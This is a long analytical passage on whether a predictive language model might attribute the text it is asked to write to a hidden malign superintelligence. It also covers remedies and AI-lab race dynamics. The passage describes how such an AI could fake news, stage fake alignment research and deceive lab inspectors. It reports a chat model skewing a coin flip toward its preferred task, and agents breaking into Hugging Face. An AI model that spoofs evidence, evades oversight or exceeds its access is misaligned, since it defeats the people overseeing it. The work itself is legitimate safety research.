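Suppose *m* is 1%, so that 1,000 worlds in 100,000 contain a malign AI. The operators condition the model on news of a disaster that would make AI rare and has a natural probability of 0.1%. The disaster happens in 99 of the 99,000 worlds without a malign AI. If a malign AI would always fake the disaster, the same news appears in all 1,000 worlds that contain one. Given the news, the probability of a malign AI is then 1,000 in 1,099, or 91%, so the model would most likely give the operators text written by a malign AI.

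If the malign AI fakes the disaster only 10% of the time, 100 worlds remain instead of 1,000, and the probability is 50%. The table shows other cases, all with *m* at 1%.

| Natural probability of the news (q) | Malign AI always fakes it (s = 100%) | s = 10% | s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 91.0% | 50.3% | 9.2% |

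The figures depend only on the ratio of *s* to *q*, so they repeat along the diagonals. The commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* who worried about a deceptive AGI staging odd events explained the effect without algebra. If a future is very unlikely to develop from the present we believe we live in, more of its probability must come from other possible pasts, and some of those contain a hidden AI.

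Hubinger and colleagues derive a limit from this. If an observation is less probable than the existence of a malign superintelligence, they expect the model's output to come from that superintelligence. This fits the formula if "probable" refers to *q*. It can't refer to the model's overall probability for the observation, because that is never lower than *m* if a malign AI always fakes the observation. With *m* at 1% and *s* at 100%, a hidden AI becomes the more likely explanation once *q* falls below about 1%. They add that the limit falls accordingly if *s* is lower, so with *s* at 10% it is about 0.1%.

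Operators would want to stay well above this limit, because at the limit they have an even chance of reading something written by a malign AI. To keep that risk to 5% when *m* is 1% and *s* is 100%, they could ask only for events with a natural probability of at least about 19%. Most of the suggested disasters are rarer than that. If *m* were only 1 in 10,000, they could ask for events as rare as about 1 in 500.

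They could try to check beforehand by having the model estimate the probability of each event. Hubinger and colleagues say this should work for predictions about the future but could be much harder for imaginary versions of the present.

### Choosing how severe a disaster to ask for

A more severe disaster does more to stop people from building an AI later, but it is also less likely, so conditioning on it makes a hidden AI more likely. The next table combines both effects, using invented probabilities. It assumes that *m* is 1% and that, without any disaster, there is a 30% chance that somebody would build a malign AI by the date of the text.

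| News the model receives | Natural probability (q) | Malign AI built later | Total if s = 100% | Total if s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| Slump in AI funding | 30% | 20% | 22.6% | 20.3% |
| Ban on exporting chip designs | 10% | 10% | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| Destruction of factories and data centres | 1% | 1% | 50.7% | 10.1% |
| Nuclear war that spares the researchers | 0.1% | 0.1% | 91.0% | 50.3% |

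If a malign AI would always fake the news, the export ban is the best choice in the table, and a disaster that destroys the factories and data centres is worse than doing nothing. If it would fake the news only 10% of the time, the disaster becomes slightly better than the ban. The war is a bad choice in both cases. Hubinger and colleagues reasonably consider nuclear war "not that unlikely", but their scenario is less likely than the war alone because it also requires the right researchers to survive and keep working for years.

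Adding conditions has the same problem. Jermyn suggests first delaying AI with something like the export ban, then looking for a gradual change in human values that turns people away from AI research. He argues that the delay must come first, because a string of strange changes in society would otherwise suggest that a deceptive AI was behind them. This order helps against an AI that somebody might build during those years, but not against one that already exists, because the combined probability of the events is the same whichever the operators specify first.

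### Whether a hidden AI could and would fake the news

Much depends on whether *s* could really be close to 100%. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, which Hubinger and colleagues cite for the spoofing assumption, lists the assumption as a premise without arguing for it. Jermyn later reread the post and commented that he "was struck by how much work" this premise does.

To meet it, an AI would need to be able to fake the news, have a reason to do so, and know what the operators will ask for.

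The ability is the easiest of these to grant to a true superintelligence. It would only have to control the text that reaches the predictive model, and it could make some events actually happen, such as an export ban. But the AI in the post's scenario has already taken over the world in secret. A system that merely outperforms people in virtually every field might be far from able to do that, particularly if it runs on one lab's computers and the staff can switch it off.

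Some events are also much harder to fake than others. Faking news of an export ban would take only a few officials and journalists, but faking a catastrophic solar flare would require false records from observatories and power companies all over the world. Elsewhere in their paper, Hubinger and colleagues discuss an even harder case, a truly random number. No AI can decide what a quantum random number generator will produce. But the operators can only show the model a record of the number, and a hidden AI could have hacked the generator or altered the record. Physical limits on the AI therefore lower *s* only to the extent that the model treats the evidence as reliable.

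The reason to bother is stranger. In the post's scenario, the AI has already won in its own world and spends a thousand years staging fake alignment research. It does this because people in some other world might be running a predictive model, might ask it about a world like this one, and might then build what the fake research describes. The post mentions three lines of thought that could lead an AI to do this:

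- It might believe that it is itself inside a simulation, so that its behaviour could affect the people running it.
- It might accept "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that its own choices are evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, so that helping them is a way of being helped.
- It might reason as in the "counterfactual mugging", a thought experiment where someone pays a cost in one outcome because a predictor would have rewarded a person of that kind in another.

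An extremely dangerous AI might find none of this persuasive. According to the post, a thousand years would be a very small loss to such an AI compared with everything else it controls, so even a weak reason might be enough. This is true of an AI that owns galaxies, but less so of one that is still hiding in a data centre and has more urgent problems.

A hidden AI might also sabotage chip factories simply to prevent competitors, a motive that doesn't depend on other worlds. For this particular disaster, *s* could then be higher than *q* even if the AI knew nothing about predictive models. But the AI might instead want more chips for itself, which could just as easily make *s* lower than *q*.

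Jermyn pointed out that a hidden AI might have to guess what the operators will ask. If it guesses correctly with probability *p*, then *s* is at most about *p*, and the observation may even be evidence against a hidden AI. He suggested that the operators prepare ten equally good scenarios and pick one at random, so the AI has at most a 10% chance of preparing the right one.

James Lucassen, the post's lead author, replied with an example that makes this look less useful. Suppose there are four scenarios, each with a natural probability of 1/8. They have to be mutually exclusive, since otherwise the AI could arrange all of them. If the operators pick one at random, the AI guesses correctly with probability 1/4, so the odds on a hidden AI double. But the operators could instead ask for "one of these four", which has a natural probability of 1/2. The AI can always arrange that, so the odds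 also double. Picking at random is no better than asking for something vaguer. Jermyn agreed, though Lucassen wanted a proof before abandoning the idea. The example suggests that the operators should ask for the least specific scenario that meets their needs. It also shows that *s* can't be close to 100% for many incompatible scenarios at once.

If each of the three requirements has a 50% chance of being met given the others, *s* is 12.5%. With the 1% prior, the chance of a malign AI after a one-in-a-thousand disaster is then 56%. The operators would still be in serious trouble even under this much weaker assumption.

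### Other explanations for strange news

The formula compares only two explanations, a natural disaster and a malign AI. A good predictive model would consider others, including the correct one, that somebody made up the news as a prompt. Suppose the model assigns a prior of 1% to this explanation and 1% to a malign AI, and assumes that a made-up prompt could contain any disaster the operators like. For the one-in-a-thousand disaster with *s* at 100%, the probability of a malign AI falls from 91% to about 48%. But the output may then be useless, because a model that treats its input as a prompt might just predict more of the prompt.

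Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about the present. If the operators show the model astonishingly good alignment research dated today, the model may infer that they are asking about a world where the whole field is further ahead. That inference would limit how improbable the research looks, and so how strongly it suggests a hidden AI.

The model might also assign some probability to all its data coming from a simulation, perhaps one that a future AI runs to influence its predictions. This possibility creates a separate minimum probability. Anything the operators ask for could also happen in a simulation, so conditioning on a rare event makes this explanation more likely too. It would apply even if it were known that no lab on Earth had a powerful AI.

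### Powerful AIs that are not malign

In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 worlds had a powerful AI but only 2 had a malign superintelligence, so *e* would be 20% and *m* would be 2%. Asking for news with a natural probability of 50% would then raise the probability of a malign superintelligence to at most 3.9%. Using 20% for *m* would raise that limit to 33%.

The share of powerful AIs that are malign is very uncertain, and nobody has a good way to measure it. If the labs use similar training methods, their AIs may all be malign or all be harmless, so having more labs would not average out the risk.

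A harmless hidden AI may also choose not to write the alignment paper or fake an earthquake. The earthquake would then be real, and people could still have written the text. So *e* is the minimum probability that a powerful AI exists, but it is the minimum probability that an AI wrote the text only if the hidden AI would choose to write it.

Harmless AIs do matter for another problem that Hubinger and colleagues raise. If the predicted world contains other predictive models, the models may predict each other, and their predictions can then become self-fulfilling. Hubinger and colleagues think that avoiding this probably requires a predicted world with no powerful AIs at all, so the relevant figure for this problem is the full 20%.

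### When the probability goes down

Hubinger and colleagues state that the posterior probability of a malign superintelligence should "always" be higher than the prior. They are discussing requests for things people are unlikely to produce unaided, such as a solution to the alignment problem, and the claim is reasonable there because *s* is probably higher than *q*. But the claim can't hold for every observation. If seeing something raises the probability of a hidden AI, not seeing it must lower that probability, because the two posteriors, weighted by how likely each outcome is, average to the prior.

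For example, let *m* be 1%, *s* 50% and *q* 10%. News of the disaster raises the probability of a malign AI to 4.8%, and the absence of that news lowers it to about 0.6%. The news raises the probability when *s* is greater than *q*, leaves it unchanged when they are equal, and lowers it when *s* is less than *q*. The silence of the labs, discussed above, lowers the probability because silence is certain without a hidden project and less than certain with one.

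Evidence about what labs have now can therefore lower the minimum, even if that evidence arrives later. Suppose *e* is 20% and evaluators examine every lab. They find nothing in 95% of cases where no powerful AI exists, and in 10% of cases where one does. Finding nothing then lowers *e* to 2.6%. If a hidden AI could deceive the evaluators, so that they find nothing in 50% of cases where one exists, *e* falls only to 11.6%. If they would miss a powerful AI 95% of the time, they are equally likely to find nothing whether or not one exists, so *e* stays at 20%.

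The minimum probability is therefore slightly less certain than Hubinger and colleagues suggest when they say that no condition about the future can get below it. Their claim assumes, as they acknowledge, that the AI can spoof anything. Without that assumption, a believable report from 2030 that investigators had opened every lab's records from 2026 and found no powerful AI would lower the probability that one existed in 2026.

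However, an observation that is hard to fake isn't necessarily useful for this. The comments on *Conditioning Generative Models* discuss RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Finding the primes takes an enormous amount of computation, but anyone can check them by multiplying. An AI might well be unable to fake them, but publishing them would hardly be evidence that no powerful AI exists, since people without one would be even less likely to find them. The operators need an observation that would be normal without a hidden AI but very hard to produce if there were one.

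Inspections, such as those Anthropic plans to allow, are the most promising candidate, because a hidden AI would have to falsify many records consistently, at several labs, while people were looking for it. If inspections took place, the operators could also include them in the model's training data as real events, without having to ask the model to believe in an unlikely future.

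## Attempts to get below that minimum in language models

Hubinger and colleagues discuss several other ways to keep a malign AI's writing out of a model's predictions. Only one lowers the minimum probability. The rest reduce the chance that somebody builds such an AI later, that an AI is malign, or that an AI wrote the text.

### Training only on old text

To lower the minimum, the operators have to train a model only on text from before a powerful AI was plausible, and then ask it about dates no later than the present. A model whose data ended in 2015 would start from the probability that a malign superintelligence existed in 2015. Suppose it puts this at 1 in 10,000. If the operators give it news of a disaster with a natural probability of 1%, and a hidden AI would always fake such news, the model's probability of a hidden AI rises to about 1%. A starting probability of 1% would have risen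 to about 50%. The operators would still have to make it unlikely that somebody built an AI between 2015 and the present, but they could use much rarer disasters to do so.

Hubinger and colleagues warned that this could make the models much less competitive, because it rules out recent training data and many useful questions. As a partial remedy, they suggested using the text of early 2023 to build data sets large enough to train future models. They also worried that a model might infer its own existence from its size and design, and then always predict histories that lead to its creation.

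Researchers have since trained models on old text, mostly to study the past or to test forecasts without hindsight. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on English text written before 1931. Its knowledge seems to end near that date. In a test using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, those after 1930 were more surprising to the model, particularly those from the 1950s and 1960s. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in surprise for several models of this kind, while for a modern model the level was about the same for every period.

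Keeping later information out is harder. An early version of talkie could identify Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on text up to 1913 and tested it on 1,168 later events. Its answers showed some real knowledge of about seven. They traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running series that a library had catalogued by their starting year.

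The seven leaks may be an undercount, because TypewriterLM could recall only about a fifth of the pre-1913 events it was supposed to know. A stronger model would probably recall more of the leaked material. Even a few leaks might defeat the purpose, since a model that had seen one article about ChatGPT could infer that AI was much more advanced than the rest of its text suggested.

Later training can also expose a model to the influence of modern AI. Levine and colleagues had Claude models grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and a smaller version of talkie picked up the modern habit of answering in numbered lists. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this influence by building their model's example answers almost entirely from words in the old documents.

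These models are also weak. On an easy multiple-choice test of school science, TypewriterLM scored 43% and talkie 56%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 77%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the questions use modern language and the old training text is full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues also compared talkie with an otherwise identical model trained on web pages, and found that leaving out questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Even so, talkie is far from able to predict decades of AI research.

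A cutoff in 1930 is much earlier than the remedy needs. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes separate models for each of several recent cutoff years, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish text, lists a family of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The largest such models that Luo and colleagues mention have only 4 billion parameters, so they don't show how capable a model trained on, say, everything written before 2015 could become. Testing that would be more useful for this purpose.

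### Asking about a different date

It would be cheaper to train a model on all the available data and then ask it about an imaginary past. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of telling a model trained on data up to 2022 that a nuclear war broke out in 2020. Because the training data shows that no such war happened, the model may treat the report as fiction, or as evidence that a superintelligence has tampered with the past, which is the conclusion the operators wanted to avoid.

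Modern models have become good at imitating old text. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for writing from the standpoint of the past, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had a dating error of 6.6 years, compared with 12.6 for the conversational version of talkie. Talkie scored higher on human authenticity, 32.1 to 24.0. But a model can imitate the style of 1930 and still use its knowledge of later events when it estimates who wrote something.

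The operators could instead ask only about the near future, which leaves less time for anybody to build a malign AI. The trouble is that excellent research is also less likely to appear in a short time. Suppose the model thinks people have a 5% chance of solving alignment within ten years but only a 0.1% chance within one. If a malign AI already exists with probability 1%, and would publish a fake solution by the chosen date with probability 10%, a solution within ten years raises the probability of that AI to 2%. A solution within one year raises it to 50%. (The ten-year figure leaves out AIs that somebody builds in the meantime.)

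Any request about the future also depends on the model treating the date in its prompt as real. Hubinger and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 by asking whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. It could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report on midterm elections dated to years without midterms, and one on snowy weather in New York dated July. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

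*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), a more careful study, suggests that the problem is partly in how models represent time. The researchers measured the year a model assumes first by asking it directly, and then by having it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there" and finding the first year at which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". In 13 models without chat training, the second method gave a year that was on average within ten months of the end of the training data.

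When models were told that it was some other year, their direct answers changed to match 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verbs matched only 1.7% of the time. Further training on text with shifted dates changed the implied year to the intended one in only one of eight models. These models were small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, an operator who writes "2040" at the top of a prompt could get a model that gives the year as 2040 but makes many of its predictions as if it were the year its training data ended.

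A model can also be wrong about when its training data ended. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the cutoff dates given by models and by their developers. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, where Anthropic gave January 2025, and Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, where Anthropic gave August 2023. A model that places the present too early would probably give too low a probability that a powerful AI exists. This might help the operators, since the minimum depends on the model's beliefs. But they can't rely on it, because a good predictor could learn that labs release models months after the training data ends and allow for the progress it has missed.

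Hubinger and colleagues propose either training models on text in date order, so that they always predict what comes next in time, or labelling every document with its true date and web address. Either method might make a model more likely to treat future dates as real, but the model would then also assign a higher probability to somebody building a malign AI before those dates.

### Allowing for an AI but limiting the harm

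If the operators can't make AI unlikely, they can try to make malign AI unlikely. They might give the model news that all the major labs have adopted some safer way of building AI. This lowers the probability that an AI built later is malign, but has little effect on the probability that an already hidden AI is malign.

This approach also requires the operators to know which methods are safer, and if they knew that, they could use the methods themselves. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a prompt can describe more cooperation and testing than is likely in the real world. Reports that a technique worked should make the model more confident in it if the model was unsure, but if the model is sure that the technique fails, the same reports suggest that somebody is mistaken or lying. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore use this approach mainly as a backstop, in case the operators fail to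 exclude AI altogether.

There is some evidence that what a model reads about AI affects the kind of AI it predicts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example in stories of AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that Claude's training had rewarded this goal. They also cite another group's experiment, in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the training data made the finished model behave better. Such descriptions may change which AI character a model predicts, but they aren't evidence about what labs have built.

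Another approach is to remove all AI-written text from the training data. The model might then learn that its "camera" never records anything by an AI, even in a world full of AIs. This would lower the probability that an AI is the author without changing the probability that one exists. But if the filter misses some AI text, training would not teach the model this rule. The leaks into TypewriterLM show that filtering documents by date is hard, even though the date is usually printed on them. Filtering out AI-written text is probably harder, because it often has no such label. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a malign superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wants.

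The simplest remedy is to ask only for work a human could do, so that a person remains a likely author. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing requests from most to least plausible, measuring how much the output improves at each step, and stopping when it stops improving. Asking for more than the model can produce only makes an AI author more likely.

This remedy rules out the most valuable requests, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also becomes less effective as AIs write more ordinary text, since even a mediocre essay may then have an AI author. Most of those AIs would presumably be harmless, though, and a malign superintelligence has no special reason to write a mediocre essay.

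### Many short runs in place of one long one

A long imaginary research project gives somebody more time to build a malign AI. The operators could instead split the work into short projects that run in parallel.

Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance to a malign AI already existing. If none exists yet, the chance that somebody builds one is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second, and so on up to 10% in the tenth. A single ten-year run then has a 44% chance of ending in a world with a malign AI, compared with 2% for a one-year run.

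The operators need ten one-year runs to get as much research time as one ten-year run. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one is bad is 18%. This is much lower than the 44% for the ten-year run, because no one-year run reaches the dangerous later years. But about half of the 18% comes from the possibility that a malign AI exists today, a risk the operators would take only once with a ten-year run.

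Under the 1/*p* rule mentioned earlier, 50 independent runs, each with a 2% chance of a bad output, should produce one bad output on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If the model's predictions already reflect whether malign AIs are common, so that the runs are all good or all bad, the chance stays at 2% however many runs the operators make.

For hidden projects at other labs, the independent case is probably closer to the truth. Whether a lab has a malign AI today is a single fact, but a model trained on public text has no better evidence about it than other outsiders do. If the model assigns a 1% probability to such an AI existing, it will continue about one prompt in a hundred as though the AI existed. The model's uncertainty about other labs therefore creates an actual risk that grows with every run.

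Taking a majority vote among the runs could reduce this risk. If each of five independent runs has a 2% chance of being bad, the chance that three or more are bad is less than 1 in 10,000. This works only if a single bad output does no damage before the vote, and it doesn't help if the runs are always either all good or all bad.

The operators also can't start each short run from the results of the previous one. A year's research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each step makes a hidden AI a better explanation. This remedy therefore helps little with research that has to be done in sequence.

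### Whether chat models still predict

All of these remedies assume that the model is a predictor. But most people use models further trained as assistants, and researchers disagree about how well "predictor" still describes them.

The essay that GPT-3.5 attributed to "an AI writer" was an early example of the difficulty, since the attribution may have come from later training rather than from prediction. Hubinger and colleagues also had trouble repeating the result. They had set the model to always choose the most likely next token, which should give the same text every time. It gave the same text later that day but different text when they tried again some time afterwards, so something about the model had presumably changed.

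They considered it plausible but uncertain that chat models remain predictors. On this view, rewarding a model for answers that people like is similar to giving it a permanent prompt, such as "a helpful assistant wrote the following". Alternatively, the model might stop predicting a helpful agent and become an agent with its own goals. Changing the prompt would then not change those goals.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, make the best recent case that the predictor view is largely right. They describe the assistant as a character the model learned to simulate, and further training as refining that character. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to state that the United States has 38 states. This makes sense if the model has inferred that its character lives in the nineteenth century. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports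 that training a model on stories about human characters can pass their traits to the assistant, although the stories give no direct evidence about what the assistant is like.

Chat models can still behave like predictors when nobody addresses them as assistants. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting. The model treated the words as part of a programmer's notebook file and continued the file instead of writing a poem.

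Other results fit less well. *Many Are My Names* (2026) finds that many of the internal features associated with the assistant stay active when a chat model plays a role in conversation, but are absent when it writes about characters in a story. This suggests that the assistant is not just one character among many, at least in conversation. It also suggests that a request written as a document may avoid the assistant's influence better than a request to play a part.

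The most troubling result for the remedies comes from a coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if it lands heads, or a request for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before chat training typically gave each side about 50%.

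A good predictor should give a fair coin even odds, no matter what the result leads to. If a chat model's preferences can distort the probability it gives a coin flip, they might also distort its probability that a disaster happened or that an AI wrote a document. The calculations about hidden AIs would then be a poor way to predict what the chat model writes, though they should apply better to models without chat training.

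Marks and colleagues accept that treating all further training as conditioning is somewhat too strong. They also expect that much more training could make models less like predictors, though they hadn't noticed this during 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *the persona selection model* thought the question especially important, and pointed to a scenario where reinforcement learning uses more computing power than pretraining. On present evidence, the predictor view explains a good deal of how chat models behave, but it isn't reliable enough to make it safe to read a dangerous model's output.

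None of these experiments measures a model's own probability that a powerful AI exists, or what it assumes about AI progress after its training data ends. Hubinger and colleagues suggest some tests that come close to doing this. Researchers could tell a model that somebody has invented molecular nanotechnology and see whether it attributes the invention to people or an AI. They could also show it expert and amateur work and compare the probabilities it assigns to an AI having written each.

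Asking the model would be less informative, since the work on dates shows that a model's direct answer can differ from what its other predictions imply. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) looks for a similar mismatch by comparing which of 2,226 facts models claim to know with which they get right. That method requires knowing the correct answers, and nobody outside the labs knows whether a powerful AI already exists.

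## How beliefs about rivals change what developers do

AI labs don't know exactly what their rivals have built, so each decides how fast to work partly by guessing. A lab that believes it has a hidden rival may therefore speed up and build a powerful AI sooner, even if that rival doesn't exist.

Suppose five independent labs each have a 5% chance of building a powerful AI in the coming year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 22.6%. If a rumour that some rival is far ahead makes them all hurry, and each lab's chance rises to 6.25%, the combined chance rises to 27.6%, whether or not the rumour is true. An outsider who notices the labs hurrying may take it as evidence that the rumour is true.

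The labs may also speed up in response to each other. If each lab's own chance rises by 0.1 percentage points for every point added to the combined chance, the five labs together add another 0.4 points to the combined chance. They then react to that increase, and the original point eventually grows to about 1.7. If each lab adds 0.25 points instead, every round of hurrying sets off another that is about as large. These reactions can't change what a lab built last year, although last year's fears may have affected it.

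### Three mistakes about secret weapons

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier. That fear helped start the Manhattan Project, which at its peak cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year. But in June 1942, German leaders decided against a full-scale bomb programme. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. In November 1944, the Allies learned how little Germany had done when an American intelligence mission captured physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after hearing that Germany had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the US tested a bomb in July 1945.

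The missile gap was a similar mistake. In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the Gaither Report, written by a panel of advisers, warned President Eisenhower that the US could soon fall behind. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND research institute, recalls in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that officials forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred such missiles, perhaps by 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. He writes that the Soviet Union turned out to have four, all at one site, when the US had about forty.

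According to intelligence records, the official US estimate in June 1961 was still 50 to 100 Soviet missile launchers. In September, analysts cut it to between 10 and 25 with the help of satellite photographs. The true number was probably closer to four. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

American agencies made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949, they estimated that the first one would be ready in mid-1950 at the earliest and most likely in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949, and American aircraft picked up radioactive dust within days. On September 20, the CIA circulated a report that repeated the old dates. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

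One reason for the error was that two spies had separately given the Soviet Union the American design it copied for its first bomb. A lab that obtained a rival's methods could likewise catch up much sooner than its own record suggested. The discovery of the Soviet bomb also sped up the race, because Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb four months after announcing the discovery. Underestimating a rival may keep a race slow for a while, but discovering the mistake can speed it up abruptly.

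The two overestimates lasted much longer than American ignorance of the Soviet test. The Americans needed more than two years to discover that Germany had no bomb project and nearly four to discover that the Soviet Union had no hidden missiles. A nuclear explosion proves that a bomb exists, but no single observation could have proved that the project or the missiles did not exist.

Three famous cases can't show how often people overestimate their rivals. Historians remember these errors because they had large consequences, and people write little about estimates that were roughly right. Even if the three were a random sample of mistakes, and every rate of overestimation had seemed equally likely beforehand, the share of mistakes that are overestimates could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 93%. The cases do show that people can either overestimate or underestimate their rivals, and that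 either mistake can speed up a race.

### How information affects a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a mathematical model to study how beliefs about rivals affect developers. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

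The teams also differ in enmity, *e*, which is how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others are doing. The result depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, they all choose *s* = μ ÷ (*ne*).
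- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case, a result above 1 means full safety. The last formula comes from the second team's incentive to overtake the leader. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to accept a safety level just below *s* − Δ. This is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value it places on letting the leader win. The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ ÷ *e* without tempting its rival to overtake.

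Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands is more careful because it may be taking risks in a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by taking risks. But the conclusion is too general, because in the bottom row full information is safer than knowing only one's own capability.

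The model also shows that teams that don't know how many rivals they have can take more risks if they overestimate the number. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, knowing nothing about capabilities leads two teams to choose full safety. If both wrongly believe that two more teams are in the race, they choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that information about rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. Teams may learn that they are close and start cutting corners, or learn that they are far apart and compete less intensely. With an enmity of 1, the formula for full information gives a 90% chance of disaster when the lead is 0.1 and a 10% chance when it is 0.9.

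Their answer differs partly because they don't assume that the highest score always wins. They vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. For example, suppose a team with an enmity of 1 has a safety level of 0.8 and a 50% chance of winning, which it values at 0.40. If lowering its safety to 0.7 raises its chance of winning only to 55%, the value falls to 0.385, so the team does better by keeping its safety at 0.8. If its chance rises to 70%, the value rises to 0.49, so it does better by lowering its safety.

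The later model also allows the losing team's safety to matter. In the earlier model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a team with no chance of winning is harmless however reckless it is. The later model better fits what happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI hadn't won any race.

It is unclear how much winning the race between AI labs matters. A lead of a few weeks might be decisive if the first powerful AI could quickly build much better ones, but a small lead is worth much less if several labs can keep selling similar products for years. Neither model accounts for the way real labs watch each other's releases and change their plans every few months. Still, both models suggest that the most dangerous news a lab can get is that a rival is close behind or just ahead, and the leading labs of 2026 believe they are close to each other.

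### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they didn't ask any lab to slow down immediately.

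Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares AI labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. Taken literally, the comparison is discouraging, because a lab would keep racing even if it were certain that everyone else had stopped.

In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The best choice for a lab with that attitude depends on what it believes the others will do, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is best whatever the others do. For example, if the lab assigns a value of 10 to a joint slowdown, 8 to racing while the others slow down, 4 to everyone racing and 0 to slowing down alone, it should slow down if it is more than two-thirds sure that all the others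 will. With four rivals that decide independently, it would have to be about 90% sure that each one will slow down.

That level of trust is hard to reach. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a lab has an enormous incentive to continue in secret while the others pause. Satellites helped end the missile gap by photographing launch sites, but they can't photograph a model. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, adds that Anthropic's discussion of how to manage self-improving AI never mentions China, and he thinks a global pause can't be achieved without China.

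In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but by 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

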